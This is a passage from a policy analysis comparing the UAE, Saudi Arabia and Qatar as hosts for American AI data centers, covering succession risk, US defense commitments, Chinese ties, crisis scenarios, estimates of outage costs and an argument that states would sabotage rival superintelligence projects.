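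| Qatar | Tamim bin Hamad, 46 | The sovereign fund, then Qai's managers | No named heir; his half-brother Abdullah is deputy emir |

One or two people stand between each ruler and the company that runs the site. If an American company ran it, the ruler could instead send an order to the state utility through about as few people.

No legislature in Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Qatar could block a ruler's order to break a contract. The Saudi king appoints his consultative council, the UAE's half-elected council only advises, and Qatar ended elections to its council after a referendum in November 2024. Stronger councils might not help much. In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, Wilson and Wright (2015) found that legislatures are associated with a lower risk of oil nationalization in autocracies, but not under personal rulers.

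### What past successions changed

The rulers of the UAE's seven emirates elect the federal president every five years and have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi. That ruler names his own crown prince. In March 2023 Mohammed bin Zayed chose his son Khaled over his brothers, and the same day made one of those brothers, Sheikh Tahnoon, a deputy ruler. It is unclear how Khaled and Tahnoon would divide control of the AI companies after a succession. The transfer of ADQ may be an early sign that assets are moving to Khaled, or just an ordinary merger of state funds. American companies would be safer if Khaled had also publicly endorsed their agreements.

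Saudi law limits the throne to male descendants of the kingdom's founder, and a council of princes votes on the crown prince. Until 2015 the crown passed from brother to brother. King Salman took the throne that January and within about three months replaced the crown prince, his half-brother Muqrin, with a nephew, Mohammed bin Nayef. In June 2017 he replaced the nephew with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman.

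Mohammed bin Nayef was Washington's most trusted partner in Saudi counterterrorism. The CIA gave him a medal in February 2017, four months before he lost all his posts. His fall shows the risk of relying too heavily on one official, such as Sheikh Tahnoon.

The new Saudi leaders also changed policy quickly. They went to war in Yemen two months after Salman became king, and in June 2017 they joined the embargo on Qatar. That November the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in a Riyadh hotel, and later announced settlements worth more than $100 billion. They took assets mainly from Saudis, but the campaign showed that a new ruler could seize property on a large scale without a public trial.

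In Qatar, Hamad bin Khalifa overthrew his father in June 1995 and abdicated in favor of his son Tamim in 2013. Mobil, now part of ExxonMobil, had joined Qatar's first liquefied gas venture before the coup, and it kept its share through both changes of ruler until the agreement expired on schedule at the end of 2021. The case is encouraging because Qatar needed foreign technology and customers for its gas, much as Gulf states now need American chips, but no great power was pressing Qatar to break the contract.

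### What research says about new leaders

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Nondemocratic states were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous leader. Such changes had no effect in democracies.

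Leeds and Mattes (2022) found in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that democracies were also steadier in their UN votes and economic sanctions. But on trade, both democracies and nondemocracies were more likely to change policy under such leaders. According to Smith (2016), when leaders change in states where the ruler depends on few supporters, their UN votes tend to move toward a neutral position between agreeing and disagreeing with the United States. For a Gulf state unusually close to Washington, that would mean moving away from it.

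These findings may have little bearing on a Gulf prince who inherits power. Mehrl (2025) explains in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* that the standard data on changes in a ruler's support exclude successions within the same royal family. By that rule, neither Qatar's 1995 coup nor the rise of Mohammed bin Salman would count, although both brought new people into power.

*Personalist Property*, a 2023 working paper, comes closer to the risk for a data center because it examines when autocracies seize foreign investments. It uses 86 cases between 1950 and 2010 in which a leader left office because of a terminal illness or an accident. These cases help isolate the effect of succession itself because, unlike coups, they don't result from economic crises, which can also cause seizures of property.

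Governments were more likely to seize foreign companies in the two years after a leader's departure, but only if he had ruled with few constraints. When his personal power was one standard deviation higher, the probability of seizure was 15.4 percent higher in those years than in others. Judging by the paper's model, this seems to mean percentage points, which would be a large effect because seizures are rare.

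The paper gives two reasons that could apply in the Gulf:

- A new ruler has no record of rewarding his supporters, so he may need money or property to give them at once.
- Foreign investors can lose their property when a new ruler removes their local partner. In Azerbaijan, a Canadian company called Fondel had a joint venture with a politician's brother. After the old president died, the new leadership purged the politician and gave the venture to a rival, and Fondel lost its stake.

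OpenAI and Oracle have a similar local partner in G42. If a new president of the UAE dismissed Sheikh Tahnoon, the companies could lose their protector. G42 probably owns the chips, so a new president could take control of G42 without seizing any American property.

Mehrl's own results are more reassuring. He found that between 1950 and 2022, countries generally did not order fewer major weapons from their existing suppliers after a change of leader, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. In one version of the analysis, a change in the ruling coalition reduced the chance of an order by 1.5 percent, which Mehrl considers negligible. He suggests that suppliers keep selling to retain influence over the new leader. Washington would have the same motive to keep selling chips. But a new ruler who wanted to buy more chips might still not respect the conditions attached to them.

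### How likely is a succession during a contract?

According to American life tables, a man of 65, Mohammed bin Zayed's age, has roughly a one in ten chance of dying within five years and more than a one in three chance within fifteen. Over a 90-day crisis, the chance is only about half a percent. His own risk is probably lower because he has excellent medical care.

A ruler's death seldom brings down a monarchy. Research cited in *Personalist Property* found that monarchies survived 95 percent of such deaths, while regimes dominated by one man survived 78 percent. At those rates, if a ruler has a one in ten chance of dying within five years, the chance that he dies in that time and the regime falls as a result is between 0.5 and 2.2 percent.

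It is hard to say which of the two survival rates fits Saudi Arabia better. Under Mohammed bin Salman, the senior princes no longer decide policy together, which an Israeli official quoted at the start of the paper gives as the reason Saudi policy stays consistent. His youth makes a natural death in the next few years unlikely, but a sudden death would be more dangerous because he has no named heir.

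Succession is mainly a risk to long contracts. In a short confrontation over AI, the greater danger is that the current ruler changes his mind. In 2026, with no change of leader in either country, the UAE went from promising to stay out of the war with Iran to bombing Iranian targets, and Saudi Arabia withdrew American access to its bases and then restored it, all within about three days.

### Are the Gulf states steadier than Washington?

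The same men have run Emirati AI policy since before the United States first restricted chip exports to the Gulf. Washington has changed its rules repeatedly since then.

| Date | American decision | Effect on the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Required licenses for advanced chips in much of the Middle East | Buyers faced long waits for approval |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers | All three hosts faced limits on how many chips they could buy |
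| May 2025 | Dropped that rule and announced a preliminary deal with the UAE | The UAE expected 500,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | Approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain | Both got far fewer than they had discussed |
| July 2026 | Ended individual licenses for approved buyers in the UAE | Saudi Arabia and Qatar got no such exemption |

Policy toward China changed even faster. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200. An Emirati official who had given up Huawei to satisfy Washington could fairly ask why Washington was now letting Nvidia sell these chips to China.

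Research on property also partly supports the view that Gulf rulers are steady partners. *Personalist Property* found that personal rule had almost no effect on the seizure of foreign investments overall. One possible reason is that a ruler who expects decades in power would lose years of income by frightening investors away. Earlier work it cites found that monarchies protect investors about as well as democracies.

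Leeds and Mattes found that democracies, too, change course on trade. Chip exports are partly trade, so the American reversals may contradict the research on steady democracies less than they seem to. Leeds also said that the foreign policy changes of Trump's first term "may be exceptions", according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Her data ended in 2018, and the changes since then make that description less convincing.

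As long as its ruler stays in power, a Gulf government looks at least as dependable on an ordinary contract as Washington has been on chip exports. But a new American rule mostly affects chips that have not yet shipped, whereas a Gulf ruler could shut down a running data center within a day.

### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's crypto company

The two leaderships also have private business ties. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly paid $500 million for its 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. At least $187 million of this went to Trump family entities up front, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder whom Trump had already chosen as his Middle East envoy.

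In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin to invest $2 billion in Binance, a crypto exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer invests the buyers' dollars and keeps the returns, so at 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the tokens. The Senate Democrats' report, citing Bloomberg, puts the Trump family's share at about $30 million.

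*Is Abu Dhabi’s Sheikh Tahnoon Taking a 49% Stake* (2026), an article on the crypto news site CoinGape, reports that investors linked to the sheikh also hold 49 percent of the company behind World Liberty's planned bank. A bank needs regulators' approval, so the stake could create another conflict of interest.

House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) calls the Trump family's crypto business "pay-to-play" and promises an investigation. World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

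No public evidence shows that the investment secured the chips. The UAE had been negotiating for them since the Biden administration, and Washington approved the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain on the same day as for the UAE's G42. But the Saudi comparison is imperfect, because the kingdom's sovereign fund had put $2 billion into an investment firm run by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

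Even if the denials are true, the stake makes the chip agreements less secure, because a later administration could treat them as favors to the president's family. It could amend the July 2026 rule without Congress, refuse new licenses, and pause arms deliveries, as the Biden administration did with the F-35s. Congress could make the security conditions harder for either party to reverse by writing them into law.

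The next president will take office in January 2029, about a year after Epoch AI's median date for the completion of Stargate UAE. If Emirati leaders expect Trump's successor to be hostile, they have good reason to get as many chips as they can before he leaves office. They would also have less to lose by defying Washington afterwards, unless they think good conduct would win over the new administration.

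## The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compared as hosts

Each of the three hosts seems safest against a different danger. The UAE looks least likely to cut off American companies in a confrontation with China, Qatar has the fewest Chinese ties that could lead to a leak, and Saudi Arabia can put data centers farthest from Iran. But only the UAE has finished buildings for a large AI cluster, so an American developer that wants one in the Gulf now has little choice but to go there.

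The table rates each host as good, fair or poor from an American company's point of view. The ratings are relative judgments, so a host rated good may still be less reliable than a site in the United States.

| Criterion | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security commitment from Washington | Fair: close cooperation, no published promise of defense | Fair: a defense agreement with a secret text | Good: a published promise, though a president can revoke it |
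| Dependence on China | Fair: Huawei networks and a Chinese port terminal, but G42 dropped Huawei | Poor: the widest range of Chinese clouds, plus Chinese missiles | Fair: few Chinese clouds or weapons, but gas that is hard to sell elsewhere |
| Record in past crises | Fair: fought Iran in 2026 but would not sanction Russia | Poor: cut off oil in 1973 and bases in May 2026 | Fair: has long hosted the US air command but barred attacks on Iran |
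| Exposure to attack | Poor: Iran's main target in the Gulf | Fair: room for distant sites, but Houthi attacks resumed in 2026 | Poor: small, close to Iran and bombed by Israel in 2025 |
| Control of the sites | Fair: Americans help run Stargate UAE, but G42 probably owns the chips | Fair: Amazon owns its own sites, while Humain controls the AI clusters | Unclear: no large AI site exists yet |
| Succession | Good: the president has named an adult heir | Poor: the crown prince has no named heir | Fair: no named heir, but the emir is 46 |
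| Scale of compute | Good: buildings for 200 MW complete | Fair: first 100 MW under construction at the largest site | Poor: no announced gigawatt-scale site |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because the rows do not matter equally in every crisis, and because larger scale makes a host more useful but not more reliable.

The UAE's rating for control could fall if OpenAI has no lease at Stargate UAE, because the company may then have a weaker legal claim to the site than its announcements suggest. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had yet to sign one, perhaps because of the war. But in the same passage it confused the site with a damaged Amazon data center, so its statement about the lease needs to be confirmed.

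### What Washington has promised each host

Only Qatar has a published American promise of defense. President Trump signed it as an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, on September 29, 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha. Under the order, the United States "shall regard any armed attack" on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and must take "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary. No Arab country had received such a guarantee before, according to CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*.

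The promise in Trump's order to defend Qatar is as far-reaching as those in American treaties with NATO members, Japan and South Korea, according to Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security*. But the Senate never approved the order, and any president can cancel it. The order also rules out legal claims against the United States, so Qatar could not sue in an American court if help never came.

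The Qatar order might still bind Washington under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public promise to stop nuclear tests in the Pacific was binding because France had intended it to be. Just Security notes that the order uses the word "shall", which often signals a legal obligation.

The order did not deter Iran, which attacked Qatar five months later, on the first day of the 2026 war. That war was a poor test of whether Washington would fight for Qatar's sake, because American forces were already attacking Iran.

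The UAE cooperates more closely with the American military than its formal status requires. President Biden named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status Congress created and only India had held before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In a joint statement quoted in RUSI's *Defence and Connectivity*, the two governments promised joint training, exercises and military collaboration but gave few details. In May 2025 their defense ministers signed a letter of intent to develop a road map for closer ties, according to The Washington Times (2025). A 1994 agreement covers training, stored American equipment and arms transfers, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. None of these includes a published commitment to defend the UAE.

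The UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner has helped it get chips, since BIS cited that status when it eased export rules in July 2026. Congress could still weaken the partnership. Members of both chambers have proposed restricting arms exports to the UAE until the administration certifies that the UAE is not arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies arming the group.

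Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the agreement makes business easier for American arms companies, brings Saudi money to offset American costs and affirms that the kingdom sees the United States as its main strategic partner. The governments did not publish the text, and the summit ended without a clear public promise to defend the kingdom (Gause, *Trump-MBS summit*, 2025). Trump also did not commit to submitting the agreement to the Senate as a treaty (The Soufan Center, 2025).

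Trump announced Saudi Arabia's status as a major non-NATO ally during the same visit and formalized it on January 13, 2026. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) bases the designation on the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. A president can end the status after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Qatar has had the same status since 2022.

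Washington and Riyadh also signed a memorandum on AI and a declaration on civil nuclear cooperation. The memorandum gives the kingdom access to American AI systems and is supposed to protect them from foreign influence, but its detailed terms are secret. The nuclear deal went to Congress on August 24, 2026, and was to take effect after 90 days unless Congress intervened (Arms Control Association, 2026). *Trump submits Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that American companies could export nuclear technology only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The crown prince wants Israel to accept a path to Palestinian statehood first, so the kingdom may not get the technology soon.

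American protection could make a host less afraid of helping the United States, but no host promises in the published commitments to keep data centers running. The commitments also would not help much against economic pressure, which is the kind China is most likely to use. The Qatar order, for example, covers armed attacks, so it would not apply if Beijing stopped buying Qatari gas.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

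Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Qatar signed its declaration on January 12, 2026, and the UAE followed two days later, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*. Jacob Helberg, who signed for Washington, said at the time that talks with Saudi Arabia were in the "early stages".

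Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined since. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports 35 signatories of a statement at the group's June summit and does not mention Saudi Arabia. In November, Qatar and the UAE were among ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list Saudi Arabia among the signatories.

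Israel's membership may make joining Pax Silica awkward for Saudi Arabia, although Qatar joined and has no diplomatic relations with Israel either. Saudi Arabia may also see less need to join because it has its own AI memorandum with Washington.

A UAE minister said membership would speed up American security reviews of Emirati investments, and the June statement promises cooperation on chip supply and wider access to AI computing. But the commitments that Middle East AI News lists do not include keeping data centers running, so Saudi Arabia's absence counts only slightly against it as a host.

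### Rivalry among the hosts

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. They closed Qatar's only land border and barred its planes and ships. Their 13 demands included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base. Qatar refused and brought in food through Turkey and Iran. The four countries lifted the embargo in January 2021.

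The American air base at Al Udeid did not prevent the blockade of Qatar, and President Trump at first publicly supported the blockade. Most flights to and from Doha had to cross Iranian airspace. If it happened again, planes carrying American chips to Qatar might have to take the same route, and engineers from neighboring countries might be unable to enter.

The blockade also produced good evidence of Qatar's reliability. Throughout the dispute, Qatar kept piping about two billion cubic feet of gas a day to the UAE, although cutting the supply would have hurt one of the countries blockading it. But Qatar had a reputation as a gas seller to protect, and it does not yet have a comparable one in AI.

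Saudi Arabia and the UAE later fell out. They had gone to war in Yemen as partners in 2015 but came to support competing groups there. According to AGSI's *A Saudi-UAE Thaw?*, UAE-backed forces took over much of southern Yemen in December 2025, and Saudi air strikes helped drive them back.

The war with Iran widened the split. Mohammed bin Zayed asked his neighbors to join a military response, but they told him it was not their war, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Jerusalem Post. The UAE then left OPEC with two days' notice. Over the summer, payments from Saudi Arabia to accounts in the UAE were reportedly delayed. The UAE also stayed out of a defense agreement that Saudi Arabia signed with Turkey and Pakistan in August.

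Relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE have improved since July. Saudi and Emirati officials posted matching messages of friendship on July 21 (Azhari, *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity*, 2026). On September 29 the Emirati vice president, Sheikh Mansour, met the Saudi crown prince during the first visit to Saudi Arabia by a senior Emirati official since the rift (Al-Monitor, *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift*, 2026). The two countries probably drew closer because the Houthis, their common enemy, had resumed attacks on Saudi Arabia. The causes of the dispute remain, and Emirati leaders still stress their "strategic independence", according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi mends fences with Riyadh* (2026).

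Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for American chips and customers, so a joint shutdown of American data centers, like the Arab oil embargo of 1973, seems less likely. If one of them restricted American computing, the other could offer to take the business. But rivalry may also lead a host to seek China's help against a neighbor, as Qatar's purchase of Chinese missiles suggests.

### Does it help to use several hosts?

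Spreading chips over three equally risky countries does not reduce the average loss. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. A developer with 300,000 chips then loses 30,000 on average, whether it puts them all in one country or 100,000 in each. Spreading them can reduce the chance of losing everything, but only if the hosts fail for different reasons.

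| Arrangement | Chance of losing all the chips | Chance of losing at least some |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 10% | 10% |
| Three hosts with unrelated risks | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three hosts that share half their risk | 5% | 19% |

In the last row, there is a 5 percent chance that a single event, such as a regional war, stops all three sites. Each host's own problems account for the rest of its risk.

The three countries largely share the risk of an Iranian attack, since Iran struck all of them within the first two days of the 2026 war. They also share the shipping route through the Strait of Hormuz and the data cables under the Red Sea. The UAE burns Qatari gas in its power stations, so an attack on Qatar's gas plants could cause shortages in Abu Dhabi.

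The three hosts' refusals of American requests have been less closely linked. Saudi Arabia closed its bases to an American operation in May 2026, weeks after the UAE had been bombing Iran. But China could threaten all three hosts at once, and a ruler who saw a neighbor give in would find it easier to do the same.

Storing a model's weights in more countries makes a leak more likely, because a thief needs only one copy. If each host has an independent 3 percent chance of leaking the weights, storing them in all three raises the chance of a leak to about 9 percent. Three smaller sites are also less useful than one large site for training a single large model.

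A distant backup site gives better protection from attack than one just across a border. Doha is only about 300 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, while the planned Saudi campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is roughly 1,900 kilometers away. A backup site in Europe or the United States would be safer still because it would not be exposed to most of the dangers the Gulf states share.

### How the order changes with the main fear

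| Main fear | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host refuses service | UAE | Qatar | Saudi Arabia |
| Model weights leak to China | Qatar | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| An enemy attacks the site | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | UAE |

The UAE ranks as the least likely of the three to refuse American requests, because it has the most to lose. It has yet to receive most of the American chips it needs for its five-gigawatt campus, and G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips. Qatar depends even more on American protection, but its AI plans are too small to give Washington much leverage. It ranks a close second, since neither country has faced a serious Chinese threat. Saudi Arabia is clearly third, because it has refused important American requests under several kings.

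Qatar's lead in preventing leakage is the least certain of these judgments. Qatar has no known Chinese AI cloud, but Huawei supplies its main phone operator, and no public inspection has tested how well a Qatari company would protect a model. American officials have inspected the UAE's G42, which is testing a system to track the use of its chips. If independent experts confirmed that the system works, the UAE could move ahead. Saudi Arabia is last because it has more Chinese cloud companies and because Humain, which would run many of its AI sites, works with a Chinese model developer.

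Saudi Arabia is the least exposed of the three to attack, mainly because of its size. Abu Dhabi and Doha are within about 300 kilometers of the Iranian coast, while Riyadh is about 600 kilometers away and Oxagon more than 1,000. Iran fired over 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE in the first months of the war, more than at any other country, including Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Congressional Research Service reports that debris twice hit the UAE's Habshan gas plant, which will not fully recover before 2027.

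The Saudi lead has shrunk since the Houthis resumed their attacks. Houthi missiles have reached Israel, which is farther from Yemen than Oxagon, so a Red Sea site would also need air defenses.

The most important risk depends on the work done at the site. The owner of a data center that answers customers' questions with an older model would lose little from a leak and should worry more about refusal and attack. For an unreleased model, theft matters most because nobody can reverse it. Qatar ranks first for protection against theft but has no suitable site, so a developer might do better to keep such a model out of the Gulf and use Abu Dhabi for work whose exposure it could tolerate.

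## Estimating what a host would do in an AI confrontation

If Washington and Beijing confronted each other during a takeoff, a Gulf host would probably keep American chips running while delaying new ones or restricting what the existing ones could do. A complete shutdown is less likely. At the scale of late 2026, a shutdown would set overall American AI research back by about a day, but it could delay a single developer by two months if an important training run were stuck on the site.

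### How often allies keep their promises in war

Political scientists have counted how often countries honor their alliances when war comes, and their answers differ widely.

| Study | Period | Commitments honored |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies | Mostly before 1965 | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defense pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
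| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

The early studies measured reliability only by whether countries joined their allies' wars. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) also checked what each treaty required. Many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions, and some do not oblige anyone to fight. Countries look much more reliable when judged only on what they promised.

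Berkemeier and Fuhrmann got a lower figure mainly because they added the years after 1945. The totals in Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) imply that countries honored 36 of 59 defense commitments before 1945 (61 percent) but only 6 of 43 afterwards (14 percent).

Storm argues that the later figure is too pessimistic. It covers only alliances tested by war, which were 19 percent of those active after 1945, so it leaves out alliances that deterred attack. It also ignores help short of joining the war, so the United States is counted as having failed Taiwan in the 1958 crisis, although the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) also finds lower reliability since 1945, but traces the drop among multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases.

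No Gulf host has promised to support the United States against China, so none of these rates applies directly. Without a promise, a host is less likely to help than a treaty ally. But Washington would mainly be asking the host to leave the data centers alone. Beijing would also presumably press the host it thought most likely to give in.

### If Beijing applies pressure without a war

Imagine that Chinese officials privately tell Abu Dhabi to stop American AI research on its territory or lose oil sales and support for its Huawei networks. The UAE would have four options:

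- **Continue.** The UAE keeps its rent, its supply of American chips and its American air defenses. A three-month boycott costs it about $400 million if it resells the oil at a discount, or $5.7 billion if it finds no other buyer.
- **Delay.** The UAE holds up permits for the next buildings, which it can present as a concession in Beijing and as paperwork in Washington. It loses some future income.
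- **Set conditions.** A ban on American military work gives Beijing a public success, but it also shows every American tenant that the rules can change under pressure.
- **Shut down.** This satisfies Beijing. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 chips loses about $430 million in three months, and Washington can withhold the much larger number of chips it has yet to deliver.

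The UAE would lose about as much from the milder boycott as from the lost rent, so its decision would depend mostly on future chips and military protection, and Washington can offer more of both than Beijing can. The UAE would therefore most likely keep the existing chips running and delay the next phase. It did something similar over Russia, when it maintained ties with both Moscow and Washington until Washington threatened particular banks and traders.

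A delay of this kind would do little harm in a short confrontation. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi took about eighteen months, so holding up a permit for sixty days would not deprive a developer of any chips it was counting on that season.

### If the United States and China fight over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would weaken Washington's best means of influencing the UAE, which is its control over the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and fighting would probably stop much of its production. Washington would then have few new chips to offer or withhold, and those already in Abu Dhabi would be very hard to replace.

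Beijing's economic threats might weaken too. If the US Navy stopped tankers bound for China, a Gulf state would lose those sales whatever it did about the data centers. Its bigger fear would be an attack, either by China or by Iran with Chinese help.

| Option | What the host gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | American interceptors and access to dollars | The site becomes a military target |
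| Delay | Time to see who is winning | Little, since few new chips would arrive anyway |
| Set conditions | A claim to neutrality | American anger, and rules it cannot easily enforce |
| Shut down | One less reason for anyone to attack it | Losing American protection in the middle of a war |

A Gulf host is unlikely to actively support the American war effort. ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities* discusses research finding that most allies give little political or material help when their protector intervenes far away, because they fear the war will leave their protector too weak or unwilling to defend them. The research draws on the Vietnam War, but a Gulf government watching American interceptors leave for the Pacific would have the same worry.

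The law of neutrality gives a host government a way to avoid taking sides. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war, a neutral state need not stop warring countries from using telegraph and telephone lines on its territory, but any restriction must apply to both sides equally. Nobody has settled whether this rule covers AI computing. A host with both American and Chinese clouds could still apply the same principle by banning military work by either side.

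The host would most likely ban military work publicly and leave the rest of the site alone. This might not satisfy Beijing, because Chinese leaders could reasonably see the research itself as the greatest military threat during an AI takeoff. A host under threat of missile attack might agree to stop that research.

### If the American lead grows very large

A host might also act out of its own fears, without pressure from Beijing. If American models began improving much faster than everyone else's, a Gulf ruler could worry that Washington would soon no longer need his money or land. He might also worry about safety. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that fully automated AI research would justifiably alarm even a country's allies, because they too would suffer if its developers lost control of the resulting AI.

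AI may not yet have reached the stage where progress would keep accelerating even without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would happen if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the increase at roughly 9 percent for the period since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

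Shutting down the site would be a poor way for the host to get a share of the benefits. Once the chips were off, the host would have nothing left to withhold, and it would have angered the United States as American power was growing quickly. Continuing without a deal would mean trusting Washington to be generous later, when the host had less to offer. Delaying the next phase would preserve some leverage but slow the host's own AI plans.

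The host would therefore most likely set conditions. In April 2026, the UAE mentioned selling oil in yuan when it approached Washington about a dollar credit line, and it might bargain in a similar way here. It could ask for a fixed share of the site's computing or early access to new models, which a developer could grant without giving up control. A demand for a copy of the model weights would be far more dangerous.

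Developers could reduce this risk by promising in their contracts that Emirati customers will get each new model at the same time as American customers. The promise would help least if a developer stopped releasing its best models to any customers, which is also when the host would be most worried.

The next table gives rough estimates, in percent, of the chance that American research at a site in the UAE stops for about 60 days. These are judgments based on how Gulf states have behaved in past crises. They would be higher for Saudi Arabia.

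| Situation | Likeliest response | Chance that research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pressure without war | Keep chips running, delay expansion | 10% |
| War over Taiwan | Ban military work | 30% |
| Very large American lead | Demand a share | 15% |

### What an outage would cost

A developer that loses a fifth of its chips does not lose a fifth of its progress, because it can drop its least useful experiments first. A simple formula captures this. If research speed varies as compute to the power *a*, then losing a share *s* of compute for *T* days costs:

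**days lost = T × (1 − (1 − s)^a)**

For example, if *a* is 0.5, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. A developer that loses 20 percent of its compute then works at the square root of 0.8, or about 89 percent, of its normal speed. In a 60-day outage, it makes about 54 days of progress, a loss of about 6 days. If it loses half its compute, it loses about 18 days of progress.

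The least certain input is *a*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models algorithmic progress as depending on research compute raised to a power. One reason to expect a power below 1 is that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

A reader commenting on Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimated that with a fixed number of human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute would make progress about half as fast, which implies an *a* of 0.43. If AI did all the research, the same cut would make progress 3.5 times slower, because the developer could run fewer automated researchers as well as fewer experiments. That implies an *a* of about 0.78, which is probably the better figure for a takeoff.

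| Compute lost for 60 days | *a* = 0.43 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.78 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 days | 1.5 days | 2.4 days | 3 days |
| 20% | 5.5 days | 6.3 days | 9.6 days | 12 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 18 days | 25 days | 30 days |

Better data might narrow this range, but the existing evidence conflicts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from four AI companies to test whether more research labor can make up for less compute. They found that it easily can in one version of their model, but not in another that assumes researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models.

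Josephson's team found that developing the most valuable algorithmic advances and showing their value took a lot of compute. But the commenter replied that researchers first found the three largest of those advances in tiny experiments. If small experiments are enough, an outage could do a developer much less harm.

Once the chips return, the developer follows the path it would have followed anyway, but a fixed number of days later, provided its other compute has not changed. As a takeoff speeds up, the developer makes more progress each day, so the same delay leaves it with a growing gap in capability.

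The formula does not apply to a training run that cannot be moved to another site. If the site stops for 60 days, the run can be delayed by the full 60. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. By the formula, losing a tenth of its compute would set a developer back about 3 days. If that tenth were being used for the final training run of its next model, the model could be two months late.

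Multiplying each loss by the chance of refusal gives the average loss. If that chance is 30 percent, as judged for a war over Taiwan, the average loss is about 2 days for a developer with 20 percent of its compute in the Gulf, 5 days for one with half, and 18 days for the stuck run. These averages fall to about 0.6, 1.8 and 6 days at 10 percent, and rise to about 4, 11 and 36 days at 60 percent.

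A developer in a close race should not rely on the average loss of 18 days, because a stuck run will delay it either not at all or by up to 60 days. If it is 30 days ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a 60-day delay would erase its lead, and a 30 percent chance of that may be unacceptable.

### Adding sabotage by a rival

A rival could also stop the site itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. Their argument has three steps:

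1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully.
3. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, starting with covert action or cyberattacks and moving up to missiles if necessary.

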